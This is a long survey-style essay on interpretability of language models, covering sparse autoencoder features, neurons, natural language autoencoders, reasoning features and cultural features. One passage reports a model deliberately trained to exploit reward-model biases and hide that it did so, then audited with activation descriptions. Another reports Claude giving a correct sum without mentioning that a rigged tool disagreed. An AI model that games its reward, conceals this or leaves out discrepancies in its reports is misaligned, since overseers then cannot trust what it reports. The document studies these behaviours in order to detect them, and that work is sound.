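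The baseline is the preference when every unit is set to its average. If the baseline is 1, the whole model scores 5 and the circuit scores 4.8, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. The team also set the circuit's units to their averages and kept everything else, which should lower faithfulness to 0. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests, and circuits made from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times as large as those made from neurons.

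Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when the researchers chose units with the usual method. The gap closed only when they used a newer method for estimating each unit's effect. Verb agreement is also a simple task, although the researchers found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps in a harder one, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital.

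Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. Their work, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most of the other layers they moved it to. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

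One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate it does not mention "John". The neuron has one output but no single subject, so whether it has one meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use:

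- the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- it has a short description;
- it plays one causal role;
- it does not divide into smaller units.

The same unit can meet some of these and fail others. This may explain part of the disagreement between the 2024 and 2026 results, since Templeton and colleagues judged neurons mainly by their inputs. Inputs also matter most for charting a text. The "John" neuron would group a hacking manual with a Bible commentary, whereas Claude's SAE separated legal immunity from medical immunity.

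Neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

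### Whether superposition survives in the residual stream

Even if neurons are mostly clean, the residual stream may not be. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 5,376 numbers, so most of their output vectors must overlap with others.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on similar grounds that models near full capacity compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, Cammarata's evidence is compatible with the reason for training SAEs on the residual stream, where most large dictionaries come from.

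The case for learned features is weaker inside the MLP. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, imitates an MLP layer using a wider layer in which few units are active. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many of its features are "neurons in disguise", and the features that change with the random seed are mostly those that don't align with neurons.

A map of one model could use its neurons as fixed coordinates without training anything. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing the insides of language models, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November. But the coordinates wouldn't carry over to a new model, which has different neurons, and a concept without its own neuron would appear on the map only as a pattern across many neurons.

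### Putting activations into words

Both neurons and SAE features describe an activation as a list of strengths. A natural language autoencoder describes it in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the loss

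loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction.

At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, because a language model does not normally receive one of its own middle-layer activations as if it were a word. So the team first trained both copies on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

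The loss does not require the description to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions also led to correct predictions about behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they added the difference between these activations to the model's own, it used an ending other than "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house"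 became the most common endings.

### What words gain and lose

A dictionary can describe an activation only as a sum of the features it has learned, whereas a written description can name a rare concept that has no feature. It can also express relations, such as whether inflation causes unemployment or the reverse, though a verbalizer may not reliably get these right.

One experiment suggests that the difference matters. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit many of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the cause of this behavior. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected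 them, and it did not reliably help. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the cause even without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. These checks cover only claims about the text. The researchers cannot check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning in the same way, so they look for independent evidence.

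A more basic problem with using the descriptions as a coordinate system is that they have no fixed axes and no strengths. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions, and a concept that a description leaves out may still be present. If someone wanted to count how often a legal argument appears in 10,000 court rulings, a feature would be identified by the same number in every ruling, but with descriptions they would have to decide whether "an employer's liability" and "a company's duty to its workers" are the same thing. An embedding model could place the descriptions on a map, but its distances would have the same weakness as those in a map of label embeddings. Distances between the rebuilt activations would only approximate those between the originals.

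| | SAE features | Neurons | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates | Yes, though many change with a new seed | Yes, within one model | No |
| Coverage | Misses rare concepts and part of each activation | All MLP activity, but not what attention adds | Anything words can express, but misses part of each activation |
| Readability | Needs labels, which fit strong activity best | Needs labels, which fit strong activity best | Direct, with many false details |
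| Faithfulness to the model's computation | An approximation with an error term | The model's own parts | Another model's account, which needs checking |

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of a complete inventory. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on decomposing models into understandable components, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

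Such investigations can combine written descriptions with SAE features. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The written descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the influence of SAE features on the reply and found that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem.

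## Whether features capture styles of reasoning

The features described so far mostly respond to what a text mentions or contains, such as a bridge, a country or an error in code. A way of reasoning is harder to tie to particular words. For example, researchers use the term "backtracking" for giving up on one approach and trying another. It can appear in a text as "Wait, that can't be right" or as "The bridge was closed, so she drove north to the ferry". A feature for backtracking should be active on both sentences and inactive on "Wait here for the doctor", which contains the word "wait" but no change of plan.

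Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text;
- it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore";
- it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

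Many features meet the first condition. The other two are harder to meet, because reasoning and its usual phrases nearly always occur together.

### Reflection and backtracking in RISE

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and often stop to check their work or change their approach. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) looks for these behaviours with RISE, a method that trains an SAE on one activation per reasoning step instead of one per token. The researchers gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, split its solutions into steps at the line breaks, and recorded the activation at each break. The SAE had only 2,048 features, because they expected reasoning behaviours to vary much less than language as a whole.

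After the autoencoder was trained, GPT-5 labelled each reasoning step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking or neither. On a UMAP plot of the feature directions, the features most active on reflection lay close together, as did those most active on backtracking, while the features for other steps were more scattered. The reflection and backtracking regions overlapped and were much less separated from each other than from the other features.

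To change the model's behaviour, the researchers discarded features that were strongly active on more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection features into a single direction, w. At the end of each step, they removed the part of the activation h that lay along this direction:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Adding this part instead of subtracting it should have the opposite effect. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the number of reflection steps changed as follows:

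| Part of the activation along the reflection direction | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
| Reversed, at half its strength | 58.6 |
| Removed | 73.6 |
| Unchanged | 90.5 |
| Doubled | 131.0 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

The same directions worked outside mathematics. On a set of graduate-level science questions, strengthening the backtracking direction raised backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3, and weakening it lowered them to 6.5.

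Zhang and colleagues also searched, without using labels, for the features that most reduced the model's uncertainty about its next token, and used them to build a "confidence" direction. Steering with this direction cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The model solved six of the 30 problems instead of seven. When the researchers learned a separate mix of three confidence directions for each problem, accuracy rose by up to 4.7 percentage points and the model used 14 per cent fewer tokens.

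These interventions change how the model writes its solutions, but they may do so only by making a few words more or less likely. In the 1.5B model, the researchers changed the activation after the final layer. No later layer could carry the change to other positions in the text, so it could affect only the choice of the next token. If the change makes "Wait" more likely, the model will often go on to check its work, because checking usually follows "Wait" in the solutions it learned from. Ma and colleagues also describe this possibility and point out that a feature for the word alone could have the same effect. The results for the confidence direction fit this explanation, since it made "Wait" and "Alternatively" less common at the start of steps.

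The labels have a similar weakness, because features that responded only to phrases such as "make sure" and "another way" would produce much the same plot. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps using a list of such phrases, the labels matched each language model's on more than 85 per cent of steps, though some of this agreement may come from ordinary steps that are easy to classify. RISE includes no test of whether the features respond to the behaviour or only to the phrases.

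### Features chosen by words or by mode

Other researchers have used words to find reasoning features. Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 features for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using chat conversations and written-out reasoning. According to Ma and colleagues, Galichin's team then looked for features that were selectively active on a list of reasoning words. Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose features whose directions make such words more likely in the output. Both methods could also select features that represent only the words themselves.

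Researchers can look for reasoning features without starting from a word list by comparing two ways of answering the same problem. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve maths problems either with its usual written reasoning or with the reasoning section left empty. They trained a separate SAE for each mode, with 65,536 features, on activations from layer 13. The strongest feature in the thinking mode was active on intermediate calculations and on phrases like "Wait, let's see". Its average strength was between 73 and 75 on easy, medium and hard problems. The strongest feature in the other mode responded mainly to the code for mathematical notation.

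This shows that the model writes different things in the two modes, but not necessarily that it reasons differently. The two SAEs were also trained on different text, so the features in one have no direct counterparts in the other.

The researchers then suppressed each of the three strongest thinking features while the model reasoned. They counted how often the model used 16 expressions such as "wait" and "hmm", and checked whether it still put its final answer in the required box.

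| Suppressed feature | Change in expressions per 1,000 tokens | Change in output length | Answers still in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34 | +454% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19 | +410% | 10% |
| 8893 | −4 | +107% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a fragile coordination between specialised features. But suppressing such strong features also made the output much more repetitive, so it may simply have damaged the model's ability to write. Suppressing equally strong features unrelated to reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. A count of "wait" also rises when a model gets stuck repeating the word, even if it isn't checking anything.

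### Putting reasoning words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether a few words were enough to activate supposed reasoning features. They ran 22 configurations across six models, different layers, two collections of written-out reasoning and three ways of ranking features. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, and one was Galichin's.

In each configuration, they took 1,000 pieces of reasoning and 1,000 pieces of general web text, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece. They ranked the features mainly by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and kept the top 100 as candidates. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations, so they distinguished reasoning from web text, though with considerable overlap.

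For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few into samples of web text. They tried eight methods, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or inserting a short phrase, and kept the result with the largest effect. In the main configurations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates became more active, with an effect size (d) of at least 0.2.

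A d of 0.2 is a small effect, and taking the best of eight attempts makes it easier to reach. With the usual threshold for a large effect, a d of 0.8, the share was 23 to 66 per cent. The effect also varied between models. In the two Gemma 2 models, 43 to 56 per cent of candidates passed the lower threshold, but at most 8 per cent passed the higher one. With Galichin's SAE, 77 per cent passed the lower threshold on one collection and 59 per cent on the other. Ma and colleagues had chosen these candidates by their own ranking, however, so the result does not test the features Galichin had selected.

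### Rewording the reasoning

Features that did not respond to inserted tokens could still depend on longer patterns of wording. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro texts that strongly activated such a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detected. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and reworded the original reasoning to avoid the pattern.

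A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half the highest activation seen on reasoning. A rewording counted against it if activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, stopping early if it found three of each kind, and then gave its verdict. It classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments, or the 117 in three further models, as genuine reasoning features.

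One feature in Gemma 3 4B seems to activate when a writer announces their next step, whatever the task. It was active when a writer planned how to share four bananas between two friends, using phrases such as "I should divide", and when someone assembling a bookshelf wrote "I first need to determine" which board went at the bottom. It was inactive when Gemini described the same division of bananas without the first person.

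The researchers also strengthened three leading candidate reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on the graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 or 13.6 per cent, depending on the feature. The last two scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so these edits probably disrupted the model's answers in general. Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

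### Why sparsity can favour a fixed phrase

Ma and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why an SAE might learn the phrases and miss the reasoning. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is spread randomly and evenly over n further directions, and its average squared length is 1. All the directions are at right angles and the dictionary contains every one of them, so anything lost from the reconstruction is lost because of the L1 penalty.

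With λ = 0.2, the shrinkage described earlier reduces every strength by 0.1, so a cue of strength 1 keeps 0.9. If b is also 1, the varied part has the same average squared length as the cue, but it is divided among n directions, so its typical strength along each is only 1/√n. With 100 directions, this is 0.1, the same amount that the penalty removes. With 900 directions, it is about 0.03, and only about one strength in 370 is large enough to stay nonzero.

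The theorem limits how much of the varied part's squared length the SAE can recover:

share recovered ≤ 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n/(2b)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives much lower values than the bound:

| Directions in the varied part | u | Upper bound | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

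A fair comparison also squares the cue's strength, so the cue keeps 81 per cent. A similar result holds for TopK SAEs. To recover a fixed share of the varied part, K must grow almost in proportion to n.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing all the pieces of reasoning have in common, so it does not show that models lack a representation of reasoning that an SAE could find. If a model also had one direction for backtracking that was active whatever the wording, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and an SAE would keep it just as easily. Sparsity would then remove the differences in wording and preserve the reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which have to establish what real features respond to.

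### Whether the conditions are too strict

Some of the counterexamples are disputable. The person assembling the bookshelf looks for drilled holes to work out which board is which. Gemini counted this as text without reasoning, but it is simple reasoning, and a planning feature should be active on it. Some of the rewordings also removed the behaviour itself. In one original text, a writer planned how to answer a question about the ethics of AI, but the reworded version only stated that the risks were greatest during data collection. A planning feature should be inactive on that version.

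The search was also designed to find failures. For each feature, Gemini could write up to 50 texts without reasoning and 50 rewordings, five of each per round, and needed only three successes of each kind. The results show that a feature's label has exceptions, but not how often the feature would be wrong on ordinary text. Features for bridges or diseases might also fail such a search, and testing them the same way would show how demanding the standard is.

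Ranking features by how well they separate a whole collection of reasoning from web text favours features active throughout it. Backtracking happens only occasionally, and 64 tokens may be too few to include both the abandoned plan and its replacement. A good backtracking feature could therefore rank too low to become a candidate for testing. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both collections of reasoning, so many candidates may reflect the style or subject of one collection.

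Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly. Their results do not rule out features that combine a phrase with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that a model represents across many features. But labeling a single feature "backtracking" on a map is accurate only if the feature is also active when the usual phrases are absent. The second and third conditions are therefore reasonable tests of such a label, even if some of the test texts were poor.

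### Training on steps and passages

An SAE that represents a whole step could still learn single words. The activations in RISE came from line breaks, where a model also predicts the first word of its next step, so they can contain plenty of information about wording.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an SAE that encodes each reasoning step as a whole and reproduces its text. The encoder and decoder are small language models. Both receive the problem and the earlier steps, so the features need to store only what is new in the current step. On school maths problems, a classifier using these features distinguished correct from incorrect steps with 79 to 81 per cent accuracy. Always choosing the more common label gave 70 per cent, and the best classifier using token-level features reached 74 per cent. On harder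 problems, the token-level features did slightly better, with 87 per cent against 83 to 86.

The step-level features were far better at predicting wording. They predicted the length of a step to within about two tokens and almost always identified its first token. They were trained to reproduce the exact text, so they had to store such details. In one example, swapping some features between two solutions changed the order of the calculations, which suggests that the features also contain information about method. But features that encode a whole step can still depend on its particular words.

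Averaging the activations over a passage does more to reduce the influence of individual tokens. A single "wait" contributes only 1/128 of the average over 128 tokens, while a signal present throughout the passage keeps its full strength. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on such averages from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and trained two token-level SAEs on the same billion tokens for comparison.

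Their test nearly meets Ma and colleagues' conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning: backtracking, planning, explaining a cause, following an assumption and generalising from examples. The researchers used 400 of each kind to choose one feature per SAE, and kept the other 100 for testing. For each test passage, DeepSeek then wrote one new passage that kept the reasoning but avoided the cue words, and another that kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

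On the backtracking passages without cue words, the feature from the passage-level SAE was active 66 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the features from both token-level SAEs. Wang and colleagues also report that the passage-level features generally stayed inactive when only the cue words remained.

The advantage is smaller when passages with and without the reasoning count equally. A feature that was never active would average 50 per cent, because it would miss every passage with the reasoning but correctly reject every passage without it. The two token-level SAEs scored 47 and 26 per cent. A passage-level design that also learned to predict neighbouring text scored between 59 and 64 per cent, depending on its settings.

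The test was also harder for the token-level SAEs, because the rewritten passages removed words that had activated their features and the passages without reasoning kept those words. The passage-level features were not tested on texts built around their own triggers. They may depend on some other habit of DeepSeek's writing, which a search for counterexamples like that of Ma and colleagues could reveal.

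Even if a feature had passed, that would have shown only that it detects backtracking in text the model reads. Someone charting the arguments in a collection of documents needs this, but it does not establish that the feature is involved when the model changes its own approach to a problem.

### Separating wording from reasoning

A fairer test on text would start from four versions of each passage, combining the presence or absence of the reasoning with the presence or absence of the cue words. Researchers would choose the cue words separately for each feature, from the texts that activate it most. Translating the passages would change nearly all the words at once, as in the check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature across languages. A test for styles of reasoning in a broader sense should keep the subject and conclusion the same while changing the argument. For example, the passages could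 prove the same theorem directly and by contradiction, or defend the same court ruling from precedent and from its consequences.

To test whether a feature controls the model's own reasoning, researchers could strengthen a backtracking feature while preventing the model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" and similar words. If the model still changed its approach more often, the feature would be doing more than promoting those words. Researchers could also compare strengthening the feature with inserting "Wait" at the same points. If they planted a mistake in an earlier step, they could measure how often the model finds and corrects it, which would be better than counting reflective phrases.

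## Whether features capture cultural content

In Indonesia, people usually put a wrapped present aside and open it later, according to the country profiles that Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used in *The Culture Within*. An Indonesian guest at a birthday party in Texas might be surprised when the host opens one at once. If the guest wrote about it, a feature could respond to the language of the account, to facts about Indonesia, to the norm about presents or to the guest's outlook. These would be four different features:

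| What the feature represents | Should be active on | Should be inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| The language | Any Indonesian text, including a physics textbook | An English text about Indonesia |
| Facts about the culture | A description of gamelan music in any language, even if it doesn't name the country | The Indonesian physics textbook |
| A norm or value | A host who puts a present aside to open later | A host who opens it at once |
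| An outlook | The Indonesian guest's account of the party in Texas | A Texan's account of the same party, or a Texan's guidebook to Indonesia |

### Languages

Languages are the easiest to test, because a translation changes the language but keeps the meaning. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored every feature for each language:

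score = average strength in that language − average strength in the other nine

For most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably score low for every language, because it responded to the same subject in several of them.

In Gemma 2 2B, the features for Spanish and French respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as to individual words. The team tested this by replacing the last noun of a sentence with its equivalent in another language. The Spanish feature was more active on a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence than on the same noun alone, though less active than on a Spanish noun. The preceding Spanish text also made the French feature less active on the French noun.

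When the researchers removed the directions of a language's top two features from the activations, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language, and usually only slightly worse in others. French and Spanish were harder to separate. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and removing it also made Spanish predictions worse.

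In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features from all the layers of Llama 3.2 1B for ones specific to any of 15 languages. To count as specific to a language, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of that language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its examples, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 features qualified, most of them in the middle and late layers. The researchers could identify the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard tool, by counting which language's features were active most often. Strengthening the features could make the model write in the chosen language, but larger increases also made more of its output incoherent.

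Some of the labels mixed language with culture. Two Korean features had labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but they were active in nearly every Korean example. The labels therefore probably describe only what activates these features most strongly. A map of Korean texts based on these labels would wrongly link nearly all of them to King Sejong.

Speaking a language well is also different from knowing the culture. On *CultureScope*, a set of test questions by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o answered 87.5 per cent of the questions about Spanish culture correctly in English and 76.1 per cent in Spanish, though the team generated the questions in the two languages separately. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for steering a model towards a culture worked across languages.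 A feature for the Spanish language is therefore a poor substitute for features about Spanish culture.

### Finding features for a country

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish one country from another. They started with CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures taken from the web, and kept the 22 countries with at least 500 statements, counting England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately. Because every CANDLE statement contains its country's name or a variant of it, they also had GPT-4.1 write statements about lesser-known customs without naming countries, nationalities or places. The final set had 4,334 statements, about half from each source.

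When the researchers used only the web statements with Gemma 2 2B, 14 per cent of the features they selected came from the first layer, where features mostly detect particular words. With the added statements, the share fell to 0.2 per cent.

For each feature, the researchers recorded its highest strength in every statement and calculated how much this revealed about which country the statement described, a quantity called mutual information. Suppose half the statements are about Japan and half about Greece. A feature active on all the Japanese statements and none of the Greek ones provides one bit of information, enough to identify the country, while a feature equally active on both provides none. The team ranked the features from all layers by mutual information and kept the top ones until they accounted for 10 per cent of the total. A country's profile was the average strength of each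 of these features across its statements.

In Gemma 2 9B, neighbouring countries often shared features. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared one for olives and olive oil. Other features belonged mainly to one country, such as those for Indian food and institutions, Japanese government, and sanctions against Russia. Most of these represent facts about a culture or topics people often write about in connection with a country. Sanctions, for instance, are a common subject in news about Russia but not part of Russian culture.

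### A model's default culture

Khanuja and colleagues then gave the model creative tasks that named no country, such as writing a story about a boy and his kite. They subtracted the average country profile from each response's feature strengths and from each country's profile, then matched each response to the country with the highest cosine similarity. In Gemma 2 9B, 33.1 per cent of the responses were closest to the United States and 26.9 per cent to the United Kingdom.

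They illustrate the method with three invented profiles:

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Average | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.22 |

A response about a warm cup of tea counts as British only because it mentions tea. Its strengths are (0, 0, 8), and subtracting the average gives (−1.56, −1.44, 5.78). The result has a similarity of 0.96 with the United Kingdom, −0.28 with Japan and −0.60 with the United States.

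The method also assigns a country to a text with no cultural content. In this example, a response with none of the three features active becomes (−1.56, −1.44, −2.22). It is closest to the United States, with a similarity of 0.26, because the American profile has the least activity. The real tasks included explaining photosynthesis and gravity in simple terms, so some responses classed as American or British may have had no cultural content.

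Arif and colleagues found a similar default with a different method. They built a benchmark of 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries and asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B for advice. When the prompt named no country, the advice matched local norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the United States also changed the models' activations less than naming any other country did. The agreement between the two methods makes the default more credible, but both teams wrote their prompts in English, and other languages might produce different defaults.

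### Steering towards a country

To steer the model towards a country, Khanuja and colleagues subtracted the average profile of the other countries from that country's profile. They used the SAE's directions to turn the difference into a change in the activations, and added a multiple of that change while the model wrote. For comparison, they ran the model without steering and put "I am from" and the country's name in the prompt.

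Two language models judged the responses. They rated each one from 1 to 10 for how faithfully it represented the culture, how rare its cultural details were and how well it was written. They also compared pairs of responses in random order, and a response won only if both judges preferred it. In the best configuration, which used Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries with 16,000 features per layer, steering gave these results against naming the country:

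| | Steering won | Tie | Steering lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Rarity | 53% | 30% | 17% |

Steering the model while also naming the country won 55 per cent of comparisons on faithfulness and 59 per cent on rarity. Steering also spread the responses more evenly across countries, but this is weaker evidence because the team measured the spread with the same features it used for steering.

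The results varied by country. On faithfulness, steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three, while steering towards Egypt won five and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost five. The researchers suggest that the Egyptian direction contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country by itself. This may be partly because the late-layer feature they list for Egypt concerns Islam and is also one of the two they list for Turkey.

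The comparison favoured steering in one respect. For each country, the team chose the lowest steering strength at which the text stayed fluent and scored higher for cultural content than text from a prompt naming the country, but they did not adjust the prompt in a similar way. They also did not compare the features with a plain difference between average activations, which did better than SAE features at controlling a model's language. The results therefore show that the features contain useful information about cultures, but not that steering requires an SAE.

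Higher scores did not always mean a more natural portrayal. When the prompt named Egypt, the story about the kite had a boy called Youssef and scored 5 for faithfulness. When steering was added, the narrator was called Ka-Ra, the kite had hieroglyphs and a picture of the god Horus, and the score rose to 6. A review of an imaginary gadget, steered towards India, described a turmeric-scented "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" and scored 7. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures. They report no ratings by people from the countries concerned, who might have judged these texts differently.

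### Less documented cultures

Models can confuse a culture that has little written about it with a better-documented one. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CulTrace* by training a decoder for each layer of three models to turn that layer's activations into sentences. In one example, a model had to name a common snack in South Korean shopping malls. The sentences from layers 10 to 14 mentioned Japan. Korea appeared at layer 18, and the model's answer, a filled pancake called hotteok, appeared at layer 22.

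Across the ten cultures tested, the models tended to settle on less-represented cultures in later layers. Before that, their activations more often pointed to a wider region, a similar culture or the model's default. The decoders are also language models and may add their own confusions. But from layer 6 onwards, their sentences matched a model's later explanation of its answer better than sentences decoded from activations on science questions did.

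An earlier version of this work, *Entangled in Representations* (2025), found that low-resource cultures were less susceptible to cultural bias, probably because the models had learned little about them. The two versions measured different things, so it is unclear when a lack of text leads to confusion and when it only leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Some overlap is accurate, because neighbouring cultures share many practices. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto et al., 2026) found that neurons specific to one culture also support knowledge of related ones.

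Customs that people seldom write about probably lack their own features, because SAEs tend to miss concepts that are rare in text. This is an inference, since none of these studies counted how often different customs appear in text and then checked which ones had a feature. The selection of countries also hid the problem, because Khanuja and colleagues kept only the best documented of the more than 240 countries and regions in CANDLE.

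Even among those 22, coverage was uneven. For both South Korea and Thailand, one of the two features listed in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B is about Asian ethnicities and cultures in general. South Korea's other feature is about Chinese people and culture, and Thailand's is about African countries. Yet steering towards these two countries worked well and brought out rarer details. General features may together represent some knowledge that has no feature of its own, or features lower in the ranking may be more specific.

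### Norms that a model knows but does not follow

A model's answers can depart from a norm that a text states or that the model has learned. Arif and colleagues tested this by adding a false norm to the prompt, such as a claim that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of answers that matched the real norm fell from 58–75 per cent to 16–43 per cent, depending on the model.

The models still had the correct information. On questions that they had answered correctly when the prompt named only the country, the researchers blocked the false norm from influencing the rest of the computation. Llama then gave the right answer 89 per cent of the time and Gemma 86 per cent. The models also took in true and false norms at the same layers. A feature for a norm might therefore show that a text states the norm, but not that the norm is true of the country or that the model will follow it. A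 probe trained on the activations could predict fairly well, before the model began its answer, whether it would answer correctly despite the false norm.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which traced knowledge of mythology through 18 open models, also describes cultural knowledge that a model contains but suppresses in its output. It notes that the same model could suppress some knowledge and also confuse one culture with another.

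Arif and colleagues found that countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also tended to have similar activations, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.52. Such countries often share a region, religion or history, so the correlations do not show that the models represent values separately from these.

### Outlook without stereotypes

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a feature responds to a cultural outlook when the text contains no country names or stereotyped words. The statements that GPT-4.1 wrote without names are a partial control, but they can still mention typical foods and customs. They also describe what people do rather than how someone from the culture would see an event. As with reasoning features, a few characteristic words alone could activate a supposed outlook feature.

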